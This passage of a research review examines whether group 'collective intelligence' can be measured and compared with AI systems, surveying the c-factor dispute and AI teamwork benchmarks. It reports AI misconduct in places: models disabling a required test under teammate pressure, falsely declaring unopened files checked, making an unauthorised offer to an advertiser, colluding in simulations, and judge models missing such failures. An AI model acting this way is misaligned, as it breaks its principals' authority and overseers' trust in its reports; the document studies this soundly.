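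In the same review, members' average intelligence predicted group performance even less well, with an average correlation of 0.06 across five samples. That figure is surprisingly low, since three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation at about 0.28. If the earlier figure is right, giving a group's members ordinary intelligence tests would predict the group's results about as well.

### The dispute over *c*

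Critics have questioned whether the factor exists, whether it also appears in groups that work online, and whether it measures anything beyond the members' individual intelligence.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed data from six samples and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation in performance across a wide range of group tasks. Many of the correlations between tasks were low and a few were negative. In the World Economic Forum article *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that team performance depends on several separate things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making.

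Credé and Howardson also worried about groups that barely try. Suppose that four groups out of 40 make little effort and score two standard deviations below the others on every task, while the tasks are otherwise unrelated. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Those four groups would produce an average correlation between tasks of about 0.26, close to the 0.28 that Woolley and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that such groups caused the original result, but the *c* scores in that study were lopsided in a way that one or two careless groups could produce: the lowest was 2.67 standard deviations below average, while the highest was only 1.56 above it.

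Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in a direct reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues gives their defence some independent support on the low correlations. Of the 171 correlations it gathered from 12 sets of group data, 163 were positive. Ordinary intelligence tests also contain pairs of tasks with low or negative correlations. In one sample of 85 students, the general factor of an individual test explained 30% of the variation by the strict calculation, no more than *c* typically does. So if low correlations ruled out *c*, they would also count against *g*.

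The worry about effort is harder to dismiss, because a group that is bored during the main tasks will probably still be bored during the final one. Effort matters for a comparison with AI even if *c* is real, because an AI system could beat unmotivated volunteers without being better than a motivated group.

In 2016, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis reported finding no general factor in 86 groups that worked online. The tasks included suggesting ways to attract tourists and choosing which students a college should admit. Only half the correlations were positive. The first factor explained 42% of the variation, which resembles the usual result, but it would explain 33% even if three tasks were unrelated. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* concludes that performance depends more on the task and on how groups communicate than on members' intelligence.

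Working online does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) compared 32 groups that met face to face with 36 that used text chat. The first factor explained 49% of the variation among the face-to-face groups and 41% among the text-chat groups, and every correlation between tasks was positive. The choice of tasks may matter more. Rowe and colleagues pointed out that there was little evidence that Barlow and Dennis's tasks measured ability reliably.

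In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Woolley accepts that the number of factors depends partly on method. It can change with whether several members can enter answers at once, and with whether the test includes every main type of task. This explains some of the failed replications, but it also weakens the claim that *c* is a fixed property of a group. If *c* appears only when answers are entered in certain ways, it is a poor basis for comparing a company with an AI system.

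In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta argued that *c* is individual intelligence on a larger scale. In their studies, scores on all the group tasks correlated positively with one another, as in Woolley's work, but members' average intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley replies in the same chapter that such studies use too many tasks that depend on individual skill.

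Both sides may be right about the tasks they used. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, gave 29 groups of students several tests, including visual puzzles very similar to those in individual intelligence tests. Groups' scores on these puzzles correlated at 0.69 with their members' average intelligence. Across all the group tests, the correlation was 0.24. The choice of tasks can therefore make individual intelligence look more or less important.

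The same experiment did not reproduce a single factor. Two factors fitted better, one for reasoning and memory and another for vocabulary, and their correlation was only 0.25. But even the two-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, and 29 groups are too few to be conclusive. The small sample also makes the other results uncertain. Social sensitivity had a correlation of 0.27 with the groups' total score, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues had found, but it was not statistically significant. The total score did not predict how well groups ranked survival equipment for an imaginary journey across the Moon (correlation 0.11). It better predicted grades for group assignments (0.47), but only 30 students supplied grades, and individual intelligence predicted them nearly as well (0.40).

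Whether studies find *c* has depended heavily on who ran them. The 2021 review covered 19 samples, 12 of them from Woolley and close colleagues, whose attempts to find *c* all succeeded. Every independent attempt failed at least in part. This doesn't prove bias, because independent researchers often used different tasks, and about 80% of all the samples were too small to reliably detect the expected relationships. Still, *c* isn't ready to serve as a benchmark, because other laboratories can't reproduce it consistently.

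Newer work by Woolley and colleagues has also moved away from a single ability. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found strong support for a hierarchy with three factors, which they link to collective memory, attention and reasoning. Under this model, two groups could have the same overall score but quite different strengths. The dataset has exactly as many studies, people and groups as the 2021 one, so this probably isn't a replication on new data.

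### Putting an AI system on the same scale

Even if researchers agreed that human groups have a *c*, they could not directly compare an AI system's score with a human group's, because a factor score is relative to the groups in the sample. The average score is set at zero, so a group that scores 1 is one standard deviation above its study's average. It is not twice as good as a group that scores 0.5, and a score of zero doesn't mean a complete lack of ability. The same group might score 1 among students and −1 among top research teams.

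The groups were also small and temporary. Most had between two and five members, and nearly three quarters of the samples in the 2021 review came from laboratories, where members typically worked together for an hour or two. In 2010 Woolley and colleagues asked whether a short test could predict the long-term success of a top management team, but the 2021 review found little evidence from outside classrooms, games and laboratories. Beating the best group in such a sample would not show that an AI system outperforms the best organisation.

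A tester could still give an AI system the same tasks and place it on the human scale, but the result could be absurd. In the 2010 study, groups averaged 596 on the typing task, with a standard deviation of 264, and the best group scored 1,169. An AI system that copied ten times as much text as the best group would be about 42 standard deviations above average. Typing had one of the highest loadings on *c*, so the system would get an enormous *c* even if it failed at planning and moral judgement.

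Statisticians call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both populations. In a one-factor model, a group's score on a task is:

score = *a* + *b* × *c* + error

Here *a* is the score that a group with a *c* of zero should get on the task, and *b* is how much the score rises with each extra unit of *c*. Comparing the average *c* of human groups and AI teams requires three things:

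- The same tasks must depend on the same factor in both populations. If planning and typing go together among human groups but not among AI teams, one score cannot describe both.
- Each task must have the same *b*. Otherwise, one extra point on a task would stand for a different amount of ability in each population.
- Each task must have the same *a*. AI systems produce text so fast that even a badly coordinated team would start with a huge advantage at typing, and the test would mistake speed for better teamwork.

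In 2010, Woolley and colleagues checked whether the factor structure was the same in their two studies and found no detectable difference. But both studies used people, and the formula would be much less likely to hold for AI systems, which have a very different mix of strengths.

AI teams raise a further difficulty, because factor analysis needs groups that differ from one another. Teams built from copies of the same model, with the same instructions, may differ only by chance, leaving no systematic differences for a factor to explain. Teams would differ more if each used copies of a different model, but the factor might then reflect how capable each model is alone rather than how well its copies work together.

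Woolley suggests also using the approach to test how much an AI system improves human groups across different tasks. The system might assign work to the right people or detect when someone is overloaded. The test compares human groups with and without the system, so it avoids putting AI on a human scale. However, it measures the AI's value as a coordinator, not whether the AI could outperform the group.

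### Tests of AI groups and teammates

Two projects from 2026 borrow ideas from this research, though neither measures *c*. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) defines collective intelligence as a group beating its best member, which is strong synergy. The researchers looked for it on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They placed their own agents there, disguised as ordinary users, to post problems at three levels of difficulty.

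| Problem | Posts | Posts with no reply from other agents | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer on 0.19% of all questions |
| School arithmetic, with the facts split between comments | 103 | 90.3% | 17 comments, of which 11 gave the correct answer |
| Counting on from the last number | 50 | 70% | 17 comments, of which 6 continued correctly |

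Two of the models that commonly run MoltBook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions when the researchers asked them directly. The network did far worse, mostly because the agents didn't reply, and nobody had told them to solve the problems. A city of two million people would also do badly if a researcher posted exam questions on a noticeboard without asking anyone to answer them.

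Only 35 of the exam questions received any comments, and at least one comment was right on 11.4% of them, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5.2 alone and 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Those gaps amount to one and three questions, too few to say much about the agents' ability. The discussions didn't reliably help others either. When the researchers removed explicit answers and showed the remaining comments to nine models, three improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

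In the arithmetic test, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution combined the scattered facts correctly, so the agents could pool information when they took part. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not create collective intelligence. Their evidence supports that for an open network without shared goals, but it is much weaker for a team whose members have roles, instructions and a common task, as they do in an organisation.

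The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, from November 2026, measures how well individual models work as teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 240 tasks, which test eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, taking initiative and handling conflict. The model joins a team of two to five members, one of whom follows a script and causes a problem, for example by withholding a vital fact or pressing the model to skip a safety check. Software then checks the outcome.

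The researchers score each model only on tasks that it can solve alone when it has all the facts, to separate teamwork from general ability. Of the 19 models tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at default settings, with 76.6 out of 100. Every model scored at least 20 points lower when a teammate caused trouble than when everyone behaved well. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, but only 45% of those on emotional intelligence, where a teammate who knows something important becomes upset and withdraws.

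The overall score averages the eight aspects, but the results give some reason to doubt that the aspects form one ability. Across the 19 models, published scores for sharing information correlate at about 0.87 with scores for taking initiative, but at about −0.37 with scores for handling conflict. The negative correlation arises partly because the scoring rewards models for refusing a worse deal. The leading models usually gave in to a pushy teammate, yet their deals still achieved 95% of the best possible joint result. These correlations are only suggestive, because there are so few models and several come from the same companies. But they show how an average can hide a skill that tends to fall as the others rise.

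The benchmark has no human baseline, and it keeps the rest of the team fixed so that any failure can be attributed to the model being tested. A high score therefore shows that a model is a good teammate, but not that a team of such models would outperform a human team. General capability predicted much of the overall score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points, so a test of general capability alone would miss part of what a team needs.

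Team size can change the results as well. In an extra experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when more teammates backed the request. In another task, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had to check their teammates' work for misconduct. With 16 teammates, they declared all the work checked in 74% of runs after missing a problem in files they hadn't opened. They never did this with one or four teammates, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every file. A model that behaves well with four teammates may therefore not do so with 16.

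## What whole organisations do that small-group tests leave out

A pharmaceutical company may spend ten years developing a drug, with chemists, doctors, statisticians and lawyers who mostly never meet. Four strangers solving a puzzle in a laboratory have it much easier. They can all see the problem, they finish within hours, and nobody needs permission to answer. Several things change as a group grows into an organisation:

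- Knowledge scatters. Four people form six pairs, so anyone can quickly find out what everyone else knows. A staff of 10,000 forms about 50 million pairs, and someone who needs a fact may have no idea who has it.
- Authority limits who can act. An engineer may know the right fix but need a manager to approve it and the finance department to pay for it.
- Projects outlast jobs. People leave halfway through, and their successors have to pick up the work.
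- Memory moves into documents and routines. A written laboratory protocol lets newcomers benefit from mistakes that other people made years earlier, although it can also preserve a method that no longer makes sense.
- Interests conflict. Sales staff may promise a delivery date that wins them a customer but that the factory can't meet.

Some of these changes help an organisation and others hurt it, so a small-group score could overstate or understate how well the whole organisation performs. There is little evidence that short group tests, including those for the collective intelligence factor, predict the performance of a whole company.

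### Technical and organisational difficulty

AI benchmarks have a similar gap. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a task can be hard. Technical task difficulty is how hard the work is for someone who has a clear goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational task difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people, or to fit the work around what those people are doing.

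Their main example is a human resources employee who must set the service date (the date from which an employer counts years of service) for a group of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first.

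A task can be hard to solve but easy to coordinate, or vice versa. An engineer with a complete specification may face a very difficult problem and need nobody's help, while designing a clinical trial is hard both to solve and to coordinate. The need for coordination depends less on the number of people than on how much they depend on one another, since a hundred people doing separate jobs need little of it.

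Barres and colleagues divide organisational difficulty into six dimensions. The examples below extend the merger case. The last column gives the number of prominent AI benchmarks whose designers claim to include each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example | Benchmarks (of 522) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other activities | Payroll can't calculate pensions until it has the dates | 19 |
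| Information structure | Who holds the relevant knowledge, and in what form | The handbook contradicts the merger agreement | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or override | Only a director may grant exceptions | 27 |
| Temporal structure | When things must happen, and in what order | The consultant must reply before the deadline | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether people's goals agree, and what they gain or lose | An earlier date benefits staff but costs the employer money | 44 |
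| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | Lawyers amend the agreement halfway through | 45 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) are claimed to test any of the six dimensions, about half of them just one. The share has grown from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026, but only four of the 522 require knowledge that colleagues hold. Among 523 benchmarks selected because they involve workplaces or games, 77% are claimed to test at least one dimension, but few of these are among the prominent ones.

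A language model did the counting from each benchmark's paper, so it could miss conditions that a task contains but its paper doesn't describe. Barres and Barton work for Mercor, an AI evaluation and data company that stands to gain if AI developers want new kinds of test. Their two co-authors are at Copenhagen Business School.

### How researchers measure real organisations

Economists have measured organisations for decades, but none of their usual measures isolates problem-solving. In 2007 Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published a survey of management practices at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Interviewers scored each firm on practices such as monitoring work, setting targets and rewarding good staff. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive, but a survey can't show whether good management caused the success or successful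 firms could afford better managers.

Bloom and other colleagues therefore ran an experiment in Indian textile firms, published in 2013. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with plants that received much less help. Better management raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Barres and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that output depends on how a firm coordinates people and information as well as on how well its staff do each task. But the survey scores a firm's habits rather than its solutions. Much of it also wouldn't apply to an AI system, which has no staff to promote or reward.

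Another approach is to ask how much a firm produces from a given amount of capital and labour. A common formula is:

output = *A* × capital^*α* × labour^(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters relative to labour. Researchers measure output, capital and labour, estimate *α*, and solve for *A*, the productivity residual. If two factories have the same machines and staff but one makes 20% more chips, its *A* is 20% higher. The cause could be better problem-solving, but it could also be newer technology, luck or data errors. When researchers have only revenue figures, a firm that charges 20% more for the same chips looks just as productive as one that makes 20% more of them.

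The obvious measure of a research institute is output per unit of spending, such as new drugs per billion dollars, but this depends heavily on how hard the remaining problems are. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The easier improvements came first, so chip companies haven't necessarily become worse at research. An AI laboratory could beat a human one on output per dollar by choosing easier problems.

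An organisation's track record on problems with public deadlines is more direct evidence. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. Because the goal and deadline were public from the start, nobody could redefine success afterwards. But NASA ran the programme only once, and nobody knows whether a different organisation with the same money would have finished sooner or failed.

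*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that company archives show what managers decided and what happened next, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. One such archive is the internal data of Spirit Airlines, including emails, calendars and spreadsheets, for which Google made the winning offer of $10 million in a bankruptcy auction. MiniCorp is a simulated online retailer run by AI agents, in which researchers can save the company's state and replay it with a different decision. The results are only as reliable as the simulated market, and agents may learn to exploit its flaws instead of learning to run a business.

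### Money, permission and trust

Organisations also succeed for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. A large drug company can pay for a trial that a small one can't afford. A bank has a licence, and a well-known hospital attracts patients who wouldn't trust a new one. Comparing such an organisation's results with an AI system's therefore measures these advantages as well as the quality of the organisation's decisions.

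A tester can give an AI system some of an organisation's resources. Andon Labs, a company that sets up businesses for AI agents to run, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, as blooloop's *Andon Market* reported. The shop can therefore test how well Luna uses premises and money, but not whether Luna could have obtained them. Trust is harder to give, because suppliers and customers build it up over years of dealing with the same organisation.

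### Coding agents that have to work together

Some AI tests do include part of the difficulty of working in an organisation. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave two coding agents one new feature each to add to the same program. The features were compatible, but the code for them overlapped. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could send messages to the other. Software then merged the copies and ran the tests for both features.

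Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

If each extra agent also added a feature, some decline was inevitable, because every feature had to work. A 68.6% success rate for two features implies about 83% for each, assuming they succeed or fail independently. At that rate, success would fall to 57% with three features and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, so the extra features alone would not explain it.

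Messaging each other helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not make them significantly more successful. In one case, a pair agreed exactly where each would edit but never discussed what values the code should use. In 42% of 50 failures reviewed by hand, one agent had clearly explained its plans and the other acted as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised.

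Those were 2025 models, and newer results are much better. In September 2026, *Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) reported that two-agent teams had solved 371 (79%) of the 469 CooperBench tasks that remained after excluding 183 found to be broken. The models had also improved, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better teamwork. On 47 tasks where the teams and a single agent used the same model, the teams solved 28 and the single agent solved 26. That difference is too small to show that teams are better, but the large penalty for working in pairs had disappeared.

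Relic gives AI teams something like the routines of an organisation. When agents keep running into the same problem, they can propose a rule, such as a review before anyone changes shared code. If the rule is approved, software helps to enforce it, and it stays in force when an agent is replaced. To test whether such rules outlast the agents that wrote them, Du and colleagues gave them to new agents working on a different product:

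| What the new agents received | Correct behaviour in the finished software |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The rules as text, with software to enforce them | 41.2% |

This is direct evidence that an AI team can benefit from lessons its current members never learned, which small-group experiments with temporary teams can't detect. In Relic's main experiment, teams with rules fully met 19.8% of the sets of requirements, compared with 14.1% for similar teams without rules and 8.2% for a single agent. However, the rules also increased token use, from 4.3 million to 7.3 million per run. The single agent used 3.4 million, so part of the lead that teams with rules had over it may come from using more tokens.

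Other tests suggest that the effect of teamwork depends on the model. In *TeamBench* (2026), dividing a job into roles raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 16.7 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.7's by only 2.2, and lowered it for some models. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested teams on planning tasks for robots. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models' success rates stayed fairly stable. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) split information between two agents on problems that one model could solve alone, and the pairs did worse than a single model at its best.

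### Agents in simulated workplaces

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from December 2024, made an AI agent an employee of a simulated software company, with other models playing its colleagues. In the first published results, the best agent completed 24% of its tasks. That score is now mainly of historical interest, and newer tests can separate technical failures from organisational ones.

The most detailed of these is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026). An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with access to email, chat, a calendar and files. Across the 100 tasks, a language model plays 482 colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The work itself is easy. In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings and tell everyone affected,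 but it may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, passed this task in one of three attempts and made the unauthorised offer in the other two.

Overall, Astra succeeded on 68.2% of single attempts. It completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only 50.0% all three times. Pass@3 is a poor guide to this kind of work because some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

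If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, Astra would have passed all three attempts on about 32% of tasks and at least one on 97%. The actual figures are closer together because Astra reliably succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. An employer who knew which tasks Astra does reliably could safely delegate more than the average suggests.

The agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters but only 69.7% of those on organisational ones. They did worst on organisational checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, passing 61.3%. More reasoning reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced failures to hold back by only 10%. A model's general capability was also a weak predictor of whether it would keep a secret.

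These scores probably understate how well agents would handle ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. But the simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones, and the model that graded the runs scored them slightly too high.

In CoworkerBench, 54 professionals also did some of the same workdays as the agents. On the checks applied to both, the average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical matters and by 21 on organisational matters other than discretion. On discretion and fairness, the gap was one point, which could easily be chance. The conditions favoured the agents, since the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. Many also had an AI assistant. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would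 compare with experienced staff who know their colleagues.

Grading this kind of work is difficult. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of finished workdays, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five flagged fewer than 40% of the days the agent had failed. In the television task, they approved every unauthorised offer. A tester who relied on a model's general impression would have missed most of the organisational failures.

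Business results can hide misconduct too. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), researchers gave single AI agents and teams of agents consulting and software tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved better business results but followed their rules of behaviour less closely.

### Businesses run by AI agents

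Vending-Bench 2 measures how much money an AI agent makes running a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent has no colleagues or managers, so the test includes little of the difficulty of working within an organisation. Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In an August 2026 version with competing machines, the best model, Claude Opus 5, finished with an average of $11,182, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competitors take customers from each other and the human figure is only an estimate.

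In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from real businesses run by AI agents. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online companies, with $1,000 per company and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each company had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and its agent could create other agents to help. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

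Astra ranked first by profit with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but lost more, about $203 per company. Over 77 hours, this ranking mostly favours the agent that spends least. Most new companies run by people would probably lose money in their first three days too, and Andon Labs published no human results for comparison.

Andon Labs' San Francisco shop has run for longer. In the company's shops and cafés, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). The San Francisco shop was still losing money in September 2026 (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

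It has also shown how an organisation's memory can fail. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on staff conduct, but forgot it and needed a reminder. A written rule preserves a lesson only if someone looks it up when it applies. Relic's automatic checks address this problem.

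### When an AI system needs no colleagues

Tests that remove organisational difficulty may overstate AI performance. On CoworkerBench tasks with both technical and non-technical checks, the three strongest configurations passed every technical check in 79% of the runs they failed, so a purely technical benchmark would have counted those runs as successes.

Organisational difficulty also slows human organisations down, and an AI system that replaced a whole organisation might avoid much of it. One agent with access to every document has no colleague to wait for and no rival department to persuade. In the original CooperBench results, a single agent did about twice as well as a pair. In a hidden-profile test by He and colleagues, one agent given all the facts did almost as well as the best team. An AI system that does badly as an employee could therefore still outperform the whole organisation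 when it works alone.

How much difficulty an AI system avoids depends partly on the size of the job. If one agent can't finish the work in the available time, the system has to divide it, and its agents then have to work out who knows what and who decides. Barres and colleagues argue in *Harder than the Task* that a swarm of agents with different knowledge, roles and authority is itself an organisation. Even a single agent would depend on people outside the system. In the merger example, it could read the handbook and the agreement in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the consultant to reply.

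## Combining people and tools into one unit

Employees increasingly work with AI, and an AI system that works "alone" still depends on people, at least to write its instructions. A tester who compares an organisation with an AI system therefore has to define the unit of comparison, meaning the people, tools, AI models and rules for working together that count as one competitor.

### Five possible competitors

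Most comparisons involve two or more of these:

- People without tools, who work from memory and perhaps with pen and paper. Level 2 of OpenAI's scale uses this opponent.
- People with ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets, search engines and simulation software.
- People with AI, who decide what to ask it and whether to accept its answers.
- AI alone, where nobody steps in between the moment the system receives the task and the moment it submits an answer.
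- AI with human guidance, where the AI does most of the work but people suggest approaches or correct its course, as when mathematicians guide an AI to a proof.

The same staff using the same model can count as either "people with AI" or "AI with human guidance", depending on how the work is shared and who has the final say. A tester should therefore record how many hours people spent, how often they stepped in and whether a person or the model chose the answer.

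Suppose that a group of people score 60 out of 100 on a test with ordinary tools, an AI scores 75 alone, and the same people score 72 with the AI's help. These invented scores support three different claims:

| Comparison | Scores | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against people | 75 to 60 | The AI outperforms people who don't use it |
| People with AI against people | 72 to 60 | The AI makes people better |
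| People with AI against AI alone | 72 to 75 | The people make the AI worse |

All three claims are true. But a tester who never ran the AI alone would see the score rise from 60 to 72, call the combination a success, and miss that adding people had lowered the AI's score by three points. "AI outperforms the organisation" could also refer to either the AI's 15-point lead over people without AI or its 3-point lead over people with it. The smaller lead matters more to a forecaster who expects organisations to use AI.

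### The argument from available tools

One argument seems to show that AI can never outperform the best organisation:

1. An organisation may use any available tool.
2. The AI is available.
3. The organisation can hand the AI the task unchanged and submit its answer.
4. Therefore, the organisation never does worse than the AI.

In the example, the people could have tied with the AI at 75 by submitting its answers, without contributing anything themselves. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, in the sense that matters for deciding who should do the sums. But if people got credit for their tools' answers, a calculator could never beat an accountant, because the accountant can use the calculator.

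The same argument applies to AI systems that use people. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, employs human staff. An AI system that may hire people and has enough money could pay the organisation to do the task and submit the organisation's answer, so it need never do worse than the organisation. If each side may use the other, neither can lose, and the comparison can't show which is better at solving problems.

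Even when the organisation may use the AI system but the AI system may not use the organisation, the argument shows only how well the organisation could perform. Its actual performance in a test might be worse for several reasons.

A developer can keep its strongest AI model for internal use, which leaves every other organisation with a weaker one. The best organisation could therefore be the developer itself, so a tester has to say whether the developer may compete.

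Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that legal, ethical or safety concerns can prevent an organisation from fully automating a task. For example, a hospital that requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis can't submit an AI's answers directly.

Checking also takes time. If an AI produces an answer every minute and an employee needs ten minutes to check one, the organisation needs ten employees to keep up. It could skip the checks, but an average score may understate their value. One reviewer argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare errors, since an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. On a test of 100 questions, an organisation that checks for such errors would usually gain nothing and would lose time.

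Finally, people override good advice. Suppose that the people in the example replace the AI's answer with their own on one question in five, with no idea which answer is better. Their expected score is then:

0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 72

This is the score in the example, so a modest amount of misplaced confidence can produce it. People can improve on an AI that is better than them overall, but only if they are right more often than the AI on the questions where they overrule it.

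### When people improve on the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both outcomes. It used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The last column below is the truth-wins baseline, which assumes that people and the AI make their mistakes independently.

| Task | People | AI | People with AI | At least one right |
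|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People recovered most of the available gain on the bird photographs. The hotel reviews left more room for gain, but the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding that the AI is wrong.

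Campero and colleagues (2022), in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, proposed a simple way to score such combinations:

ratio = score of people with the computer ÷ the higher of the two scores alone

A ratio above 1 means that the combination beat both people alone and the computer alone, which is equivalent to strong synergy in a human group. In the invented example, the ratio is 72 ÷ 75, or 0.96. Dividing by the people's score instead would give 1.2, which looks like a 20% improvement.

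Campero and colleagues applied the ratio to 79 results from recent experiments. The average was 0.96, more than half of the studies found a decrease, and the highest ratio was 1.36. The supplement to a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, lists all the results. In the best case, people answered 57% of questions correctly and the computer 50%, but together they reached 78%. In the worst, people scored 17% at editing the ingredients of recipes and the computer 75%, but together they scored only 33%. The supplement also describes a survey of 49 researchers, most of whom had worked on these experiments. Their median guess for the average ratio was 1.2.

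The ratio depends on the scale of measurement. If a screening method improves from 98% accuracy to 99%, the ratio is only 1.01, although the number of errors has halved. For such cases, the supplement suggests converting each accuracy *x* to *x* ÷ (1 − *x*), the odds of being right. The odds rise from 49 to 99, a ratio of about 2. Both figures are correct, so a tester who chooses the scale after seeing the results can make the same improvement look trivial or large.

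Campero and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 programmers recreated web pages, once with and once without GPT-3, a language model from 2020. With GPT-3, the programmer described each part of the page, such as a green button with certain words on it, in ordinary English, and the model wrote the code. Programmers worked 17% faster with the model, or 27% faster after adjusting for practice and for differences between the pages.

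Fifty people who couldn't program used GPT-3 to do the task about as well as the programmers and at lower cost, although neither they nor GPT-3 could have done it alone. The ratio is undefined in this case because its denominator, the higher of the two solo scores, is zero. The experiment also tested only one generation of AI. In 2023, the reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour suspected that GPT-4 had already pushed the programmers' ratio below 1, because it could write code faster and better than many people.

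### The evidence from hundreds of experiments

That review led the researchers to drop the GPT-3 experiments and expand their search from 25 papers to 74. They published the result as the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The two papers are successive versions of one investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The meta-analysis combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

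| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
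| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

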